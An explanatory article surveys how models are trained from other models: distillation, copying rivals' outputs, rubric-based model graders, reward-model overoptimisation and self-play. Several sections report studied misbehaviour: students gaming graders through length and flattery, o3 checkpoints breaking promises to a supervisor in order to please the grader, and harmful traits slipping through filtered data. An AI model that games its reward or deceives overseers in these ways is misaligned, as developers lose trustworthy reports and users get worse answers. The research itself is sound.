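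DeepSeek and NVIDIA disagree about how to score the tokens. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, because scoring only the token the student wrote gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, matching many tokens at once brought no improvement and did worse on some agent tasks. NVIDIA suspects the teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable when the student has produced text that the teacher would never have written.

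Like DeepSeek, NVIDIA used more than ten teachers. It ran the process in two rounds and published some of the most detailed results. The last column below shows how much of the student's original gap to the teacher had closed.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |
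| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student learned most of its teachers' skill at using tools but little of the reasoning teacher's gains on expert questions. According to NVIDIA, this is because a teacher can only score what the student writes. The teacher can make a good action more frequent if the student already takes it sometimes, but it has nothing to reward if the student almost never produces the right line of reasoning.

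Results from a short warm-up support this account. Before distillation, NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned the student on data from the teachers' training. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the student scored 46.7 after distillation with the warm-up and 35.3 without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up added only 0.4 points, probably because the teacher had learned from a large body of reasoning examples that a brief warm-up couldn't replace.

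Other work supports this. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success: the teacher and student must have compatible reasoning patterns, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), small students never did as well in one attempt after distillation as in many attempts before it. Problems a student had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. On this evidence, on-policy distillation mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

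### What the student loses

A student model can do well on the tasks it was trained on and still fall short of its teacher on others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested this on a tiny model built for the purpose. They pre-trained it on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. A student that learned from this teacher gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length. On problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, it gained only 76% to 86%.

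The losses were more serious in Qwen3-8B. Its distilled versions scored 96% to 103% as high as their teachers on mathematics similar to the training problems, but 2% to 16% lower than the original model on harder competition problems. Some of the teachers had also got worse at the harder problems. To rule that out as the whole cause, the researchers used Qwen3-32B as a teacher, which was better at those problems than the student. The student still scored nearly 4% lower on them than before distillation.

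Students also did not automatically combine skills they had learned separately. One student learned from one teacher for coding and another for long documents, and it improved at both skills. But on coding tasks that involved long documents, it did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% lower than the best teacher on the combined tasks.

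These experiments used small models and narrow training data. Reinforcement learning on the same data mixtures caused larger losses than distillation did, and the losses disappeared when Wang and colleagues used both broader data and more capable teachers. The results therefore point more to a problem with narrow training data than to a limit of distillation itself. A student is likely to keep an ability only if the training tasks exercise it.

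Developers guard against such losses by including an older version of the student among its teachers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA gave this "self-anchor" a 10% share alongside four specialist teachers. Only Super had this stage, and some of its scores still peaked within a few steps and then declined.

A student can even regain a lost ability by learning from an older version of itself. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then trained it with the original model as its teacher, and its instruction score recovered to 83% while its knowledge score rose to 41%. The teacher knew less about the company than the student did, but it could still teach the student to follow instructions.

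### Recipes without multi-teacher distillation

Some strong models skip the on-policy stage. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 learned text and vision tasks through joint reinforcement learning, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, went through separate stages for reasoning, agent work and general use, according to Interconnects.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes another alternative. The company trained three specialists by reinforcement learning: one for science, mathematics and competitive coding, one for coding agents and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It merged them by fine-tuning a single model on their recorded answers and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning. This is the simplest form of distillation, with teachers that Microsoft trained itself.

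When Microsoft used the same technique to restart a specialist's training from a fresh base model, about a million reasoning records were enough to match the teacher. Using far more helped little and risked making the model too uniform to explore well afterwards. Records from several late stages of the teacher's training worked better than records from the last stage alone, probably because they were more varied. Including attempts with wrong final answers made little difference.

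No developer has published a comparison of both kinds of merging on the same specialists. NVIDIA's warm-up result suggests that the two are complementary, with fine-tuning introducing new behavior and on-policy distillation making it reliable. People also made the main choices in these recipes, so the training was model-supervised but not model-led. Microsoft's staff, for example, repeatedly adjusted the mixture of answers after looking at benchmarks and human evaluations.

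### Copying a rival's model

Most openly documented cases of training on outputs from another company's model involve models that anyone may download. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists training answers from several DeepSeek models, GLM-5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The evidence about closed models is mostly accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they contributed to any model's ability.

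A company that copies a closed model can normally see only the text that model produces. It can fine-tune a student on this text, but it can't get the closed model's probability for each token of the student's own attempts. Early studies of this kind of copying were discouraging. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Human raters found them competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

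Imitation works much better when the answers include worked reasoning. Thinking Machines cites a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 69.7% on AIME 2024 after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so these models probably learned to use knowledge they already had.

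The same report argues that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher. This is true of pure imitation, but developers seldom rely on imitation alone. NVIDIA built its reasoning teacher by fine-tuning a version of Nemotron on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the mathematics problems with known answers, it kept only the solutions that a separate model judged to match the reference answer. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, mainly in the humanities and social sciences.

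The student model scored 92.5 on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, ahead of the 88.0 scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that had supplied its training answers. It trailed by 2.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and the two were within a point on four other benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was running at its middle level of effort, so the student's lead might shrink or vanish at the highest level. The student also had help from reference answers and further training.

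Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have stayed some months behind the best closed ones. This lag doesn't prove that copying limits how good a model can become, because it could have other causes. A developer copying a model can't start until that model is available, and then needs time to collect its answers and to train and release a new model. The developer would therefore trail for part of each cycle even if each copy ended up better than its teacher. Differences in computing power and data could also produce a lag without any copying.

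For comparison, Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling other developers' models. It also left synthetic text out of pre-training and tried to remove AI-written pages. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* argues that a model that imitates another remains tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. Yet MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0 on Terminal Bench 2.0, against 67.9 for DeepSeek V4 and 75.1 for GPT-5.4. The result shows that a model can trail the leaders without having learned from them, but it isn't evidence in favor of copying, because MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model and had no targeted training for that test.

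### Traits that pass over with the skill

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that broke the required format, leaving only numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The original model named owls as its favorite animal about 12% of the time, while the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. Harmful tendencies transferred in a similar way, and traits also transferred through computer code and written reasoning.

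The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, apparently because they had started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers carried traces of the teacher's weights rather than a hidden message that any model could learn. Such traces would affect only a student with nearly the same weights.

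A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that further training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output, its weights change by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

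Δ · *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ = *η*|*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. So copying the teacher on any input at all, even lists of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later work found that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different text. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Training the student on text it writes itself may also help, since *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* found that this could reduce the transfer of a teacher's incidental style.

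Unwanted traits can get past a filter in ways other than subliminal learning. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Because the effect requires shared weights, the risk depends on how a developer uses distillation. Specialists and students that come from one base model meet this condition exactly, so a flaw that one specialist picks up in its own training could reach the merged model through data that looks harmless. A successor pre-trained from scratch would be much less exposed to this effect, even if the old model wrote most of its training answers.

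## Models that grade other models during training

In distillation, the student is trained to match the teacher's output. A grading model instead judges the student's finished answers, and it may be able to judge an answer it couldn't have written. Grading therefore looks like a better way to train a student that outperforms its trainer, as long as the grades stay accurate while the student trains on them.

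### How a judgement becomes a reward

For questions that no program can check, developers often have a model grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained small models this way on medical and scientific questions. Each training step works as follows:

1. A program picks a prompt and its rubric. The prompt might ask whether someone who takes blood-pressure medicine can also take ibuprofen.
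2. The student writes several answers. Yang and colleagues used 16 per prompt.
3. The grading model reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met.
4. The program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight, which gives a reward between 0 and 1.
5. It subtracts the average reward for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

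Suppose the ibuprofen rubric gives 5 points for warning that the drug can raise blood pressure, 3 for naming the medicines it interferes with and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist. Four answers might come out like this:

| Criteria met | Reward | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| Warning and pharmacist | 0.7 | +0.34 |
| Medicines and pharmacist | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| Pharmacist only | 0.2 | −1.37 |

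If all four answers had the same reward, every push would be zero and the student would learn nothing from the prompt. If the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the last answer would get a push of −1.73, stronger than any in the table. So once most answers score near the maximum, a small grading mistake can move the student as much as a real difference in quality did earlier in training.

### From human rankings to written criteria

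InstructGPT's reward model turned people's rankings into scores. In the usual formula, if two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, people should prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). They should choose an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. However, developers need a new set of human comparisons whenever they change what they want.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human labels for harmful answers with a short list of principles, though people still judged helpfulness. A model used the principles to criticise and revise its own drafts, then chose the better of two answers to supply labels for reinforcement learning. The company wanted to supervise models at a larger scale and to change objectives without collecting new human labels.

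Anthropic still uses a constitution in training. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles. The version it published in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Public recipes no longer use reward models as the main target of reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects. Timbers thinks this is partly fashion, because NVIDIA kept a stage of traditional human-preference training for Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it. OLMo 3's developers made some of its preference pairs without a grader, by pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family and treating the larger model's answer as better.

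*Chasing the Tail* (2025) notes that rubrics have spread to science, health, instruction following and agent tasks. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. RubricHub, a large training collection, contains automatically generated rubrics based on reference answers. People can therefore hand most of the rubric writing, as well as the grading, to models. They still write the principles and some of the rubrics, and grade samples to check the graders.

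In a toy experiment described in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, without any written criteria, and used the rating as the reward. He ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some wrote that they had feelings, one wrote incoherent strings of hyphenated words, and one wrote that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10". Most of the prompts were about the model itself, which probably increased these differences.

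### How accurate the graders are

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible graders with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, each grader decided which criteria a small model's answers met.

| Grader | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Science criteria wrongly passed | Science criteria wrongly failed |
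|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

"Wrongly" here means against the panel's majority, and the panel makes mistakes too. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 when compared with human graders on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. Human experts agree with one another about as well on similar tests, so a better grader might not score much higher.

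The weak graders' mistakes were mostly undeserved passes, which do the most damage in training because the student can repeat whatever earned them. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved passes from four training runs. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming a drug without the required dose. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

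Graders also have biases that don't depend on the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that include assurances of their own quality. When a grader compares two answers, it may favor whichever comes first. Developers can detect this by repeating the comparison with the order reversed, or avoid it by having the grader grade answers one at a time. A grader may also prefer text in its own style, which is one reason to check its grades with models from other families, as Yang's and Mahmoud's teams both did.

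### Over-optimisation

Purely random grading errors would waste some training but wouldn't make the student worse. Suppose that true quality and grading error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. An answer graded two points above average is then expected to be one point better than average. Choosing a higher-graded answer always raises expected quality, by half the difference in grades.

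Quality falls when a student finds something that raises its grade without improving the answer, and keeps doing more of it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained students to score well with the small graders, while tracking the scores the large model gave.

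Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting version, which measures how far training has moved it. The true score *R*, measured from the student's starting level, followed

*R* = *d* (α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning, and

*R* = *d* (α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, where the student writes *n* answers and the grader picks one.

The constants α and β depend on the grader. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, reinforcement learning raises true quality to a peak of 1.36 at *d* = 2.7. Quality then falls to 0.98 at *d* = 5 and returns to its starting level at *d* = 7.4, while the small grader's score keeps rising. Larger graders had a lower β. With β at 0.4, quality peaks later and higher, reaching 1.79 at *d* = 4.5.

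Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In that study, correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

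Rubrics haven't solved this problem either. Yang and colleagues trained a student model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, check the student on questions from outside the training set. On medical questions, both graders' scores rose until about step 240. After that, Claude's score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, the student had dropped more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

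The researchers' remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick always pays. The results for an 8-billion-parameter student were:

| Questions and method | Claude's score at its peak | Claude's average score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 98.0 |
| Medical, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 97.6 |
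| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 94.8 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 95.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak, so a developer who stopped at the right step would get most of the benefit. The training reward can't be used to find that step, because it was close to its maximum in all four cases, including the one where the student had become much worse.

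Students learn more from a better grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini as grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned medical credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as grader, it rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. On HealthBench, the student graded by GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the student graded by GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

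Even so, the student trained with the strong grader had learned to write answers that were worse by another standard. The panel preferred its medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging against the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained student's answers on 78.4% when comparing them without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

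The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% covered errors or things to leave out, so a long answer that mentioned everything scored well. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. No people took part in this comparison, though, and people might penalize the extra length less than the models did. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair defects in the rubric before training begins, which might catch some of these omissions.

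More human judgement also helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given number of preference comparisons can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence the developer allows, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that training should stop when the student's distance from its starting point reaches a limit proportional to the logarithm of the amount of data. In tests that treated a 70-billion-parameter model's judgments as the truth and used graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation. The theory assumes that a grader learns only from the comparisons. A large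 grader has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so it may need far fewer comparisons.

### Students that learn to aim at the grader

A student can exploit a grader without being aware that it exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of such reward hacking, in which a boat in a video game learned to spin in circles because this scored well. In reward-seeking, by contrast, a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly. For instance, it may refrain from cheating on a coding test because it expects the grader to notice.

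Good behavior of this kind looks the same as genuine good behavior until the grader rewards different results from those the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They used fine-tuning because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognized a test.

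Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found the same trend with harmless coding-style questions, such as which form of loop to write. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds a made-up European regulation as a control. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little, so it hadn't just become more obedient to authority in general.

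These results come from a single training run, and from versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training, so they may not hold everywhere. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect, possibly because OLMo 3's training recipe was much simpler than those of leading laboratories. The grader in these experiments also need not be a model. A student can learn to aim at unit tests too, but a model grader usually leaves it more room to produce wrong answers that look right.

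Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, so more variety may encourage it, even though a trick that works on one task should fail on others.

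In a hypothetical run of 10,000 training steps split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the student gets 1,000 steps to learn each task's own methods. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10 steps for each. In both cases it gets 10,000 steps of practice at working out what the grader rewards, so variety gives that habit an advantage over methods that are useful for only one task.

*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a toy model, but only by assuming that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward. The same is true of careful reasoning, and developers want varied training to build general skills like these. Variety should therefore strengthen both general skills and thinking about the grader, and nobody has shown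 which gains more in a frontier model's training.

### Beyond the grader's own ability

A grader can improve a student that writes better than it does. Gao and colleagues used a grader with only 12 million parameters to train students with 1.2 billion and 6 billion, and both improved before they peaked. The larger student gained less, but it didn't exploit the grader any faster. However, the grader had learned from a 6-billion-parameter model's labels, so it passed on some of that much stronger model's judgement. The students were also GPT-3 models from before 2022, which are unlikely to have reasoned about how to get high scores from a grader.

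Training a student beyond what its grader can judge is much harder. If the grader can't tell a good answer from an excellent one, both get the same grade, and training doesn't favor the excellent one. *Chasing the Tail* argues that the grader's accuracy matters most among the best answers, which are the hardest for it to tell apart. A student might still apply what it learns from questions the grader judges well to harder ones that the grader doesn't. But if the grader has a systematic bias on the harder questions, continuing to train on its grades for them will make the student worse.

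A grader can judge better if it has a reference answer, a detailed rubric or the result of running the code. Splitting a judgement into small questions also lets a less capable model assess an answer it couldn't have written. In each case, though, some of the improvement comes from information the grader didn't have on its own.

The problem is worst for a model meant to become the best in the world. Yang's and Mahmoud's teams used stronger models to detect that their students were getting worse, but a developer at the frontier may not have a stronger model. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs no outside judge. They measured how much the student's answers changed when it could see the rubric. That difference usually stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the student's peak, as judged by the panel. The method can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it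 can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover.

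## How a student can become better than its teacher

A developer whose model is already the best in the world has no stronger model to copy. To surpass the current model, the next one has to learn something the current model's ordinary answers don't contain.

### Why imitation stops near the teacher

Imitation alone can't supply this. Let *p*(*y*) be the teacher's probability of giving answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the student's. The student's average loss on the teacher's answers is

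−Σ *p*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) + forward KL.

The first term on the right depends only on the teacher, so the loss is lowest when the forward KL is zero and the student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher gets a question wrong 30% of the time, the student with the lowest possible loss does too.

Real students don't imitate perfectly, and developers seldom train them on everything a teacher writes. Both facts leave room for improvement.

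### Keeping only the answers that pass a check

A student can become better than its teacher by training on only the teacher's correct answers. To collect them, the developer asks the teacher each question several times and keeps the answers that pass an external check. Suppose the teacher gets a certain kind of question right 30% of the time. In eight independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. With a perfect check, the developer therefore gets a correct training example for about 94% of the questions.

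Real checks make mistakes. Unit tests, for example, can miss a bug. If the teacher is right with probability *p*, and the check passes every right answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Teacher right per try | At least one success in eight tries | Accepted answers that are right, if the check passes 10% of wrong ones | If it passes 1% | If it passes 0.1% |
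|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

A model meant to surpass its teacher most needs to learn the tasks in the bottom row. In 8,000 tries at such tasks, the teacher gives about 80 right answers and 7,920 wrong ones. A check that passes a tenth of the wrong answers lets 792 through, so wrong answers outnumber right ones by about ten to one. Running the same check twice won't help if it makes the same mistakes both times.

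Progress on easier tasks can bring harder ones within reach. If a student learns to solve 10% of the time the problems its teacher solved 1% of the time, it can become the next teacher, and the data that passes the same imperfect check will then contain a much smaller share of wrong answers.

Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, is an early example of a student that outperformed its teacher in some subjects. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team had a model answer each collected question several times. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and also dropped those with entirely inconsistent answers. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. This vote is not an external check, but the team also ran tests on synthetic code.

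phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, by 56.1 to 50.6 on graduate-level science questions and by 80.4 to 74.6 on competition mathematics. It also did well on mathematics contests held after the team had collected its training data, so memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. But it trailed GPT-4o on the other 11 benchmarks in the comparison, and on the short factual questions of SimpleQA it scored 3.0 against 39.4. Nor do the results show how much selection contributed. Microsoft also collected tens of millions of problems from people, and found human-written questions substantially more effective than synthetic ones.

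### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning with external checks repeats this kind of selection many times, using the student's own attempts. The imitation ceiling doesn't apply because the student isn't copying a teacher. But the method may face the same limit as on-policy distillation, because no attempt earns a reward if the student never produces a right answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods do stop there. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its expected pass@*k* on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

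Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one try per problem has risen from 5% to 45%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 128 tries has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of tries. But DeepSeek-R1 got much of its own reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, so the same question applies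 to it.

One objection is that a base model with a thousand tries may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer only if a judging model also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. But lucky guesses can't fully explain the base model's success with many tries. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the unit tests. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them.

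Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@*k* falls but dispute what this means. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256 but can make the model's solutions less varied. In their 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised the one-try score on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

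During the same kind of training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on such problems makes the failed attempts less likely, which raises the probability of approaches the model hasn't tried. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems on rare attempts, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

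A more controlled experiment supports Yue's side. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols, taught 1.5-billion-parameter models to solve its problems by working forwards, backwards or both, and then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. Models that knew one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy, while models that knew both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. No model invented a new method. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports that after reinforcement learning, models scored near zero on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

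A model can still reach new results by becoming more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Consider a proof of 50 steps, where one mistake ruins the whole:

| Success per step | Success on the whole proof | At least one success in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
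| 95% | 7.7% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 61% | Almost 100% |

A model that gets each step of a proof right 95% of the time, up from 80%, can routinely complete proofs that were previously out of reach, even if it has learned no new kind of step. *Composition-RL* (2026) offers some evidence that such gains extend to longer chains. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems that combined two questions solved 69% of problems that combined three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

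Studies of models' internal workings haven't settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible, since a model could form a few new features without changing how it represents errors.

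Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more reliable, which lets them solve longer problems. The evidence that it produces new strategies is weak. But the main experiments on both sides used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how much a frontier model discovers during far longer training.

### Self-play

Board games are the clearest case of a system surpassing every available teacher. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program explored where they might lead. The search usually chose better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Within a day of training in each game, AlphaZero could beat the best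 existing program.

AlphaZero's teacher was, in effect, the student itself with more computing time for each move. The method worked so well because the rules determine the result of every game without error and the opponent always plays at about the student's level. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play back further, to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s.

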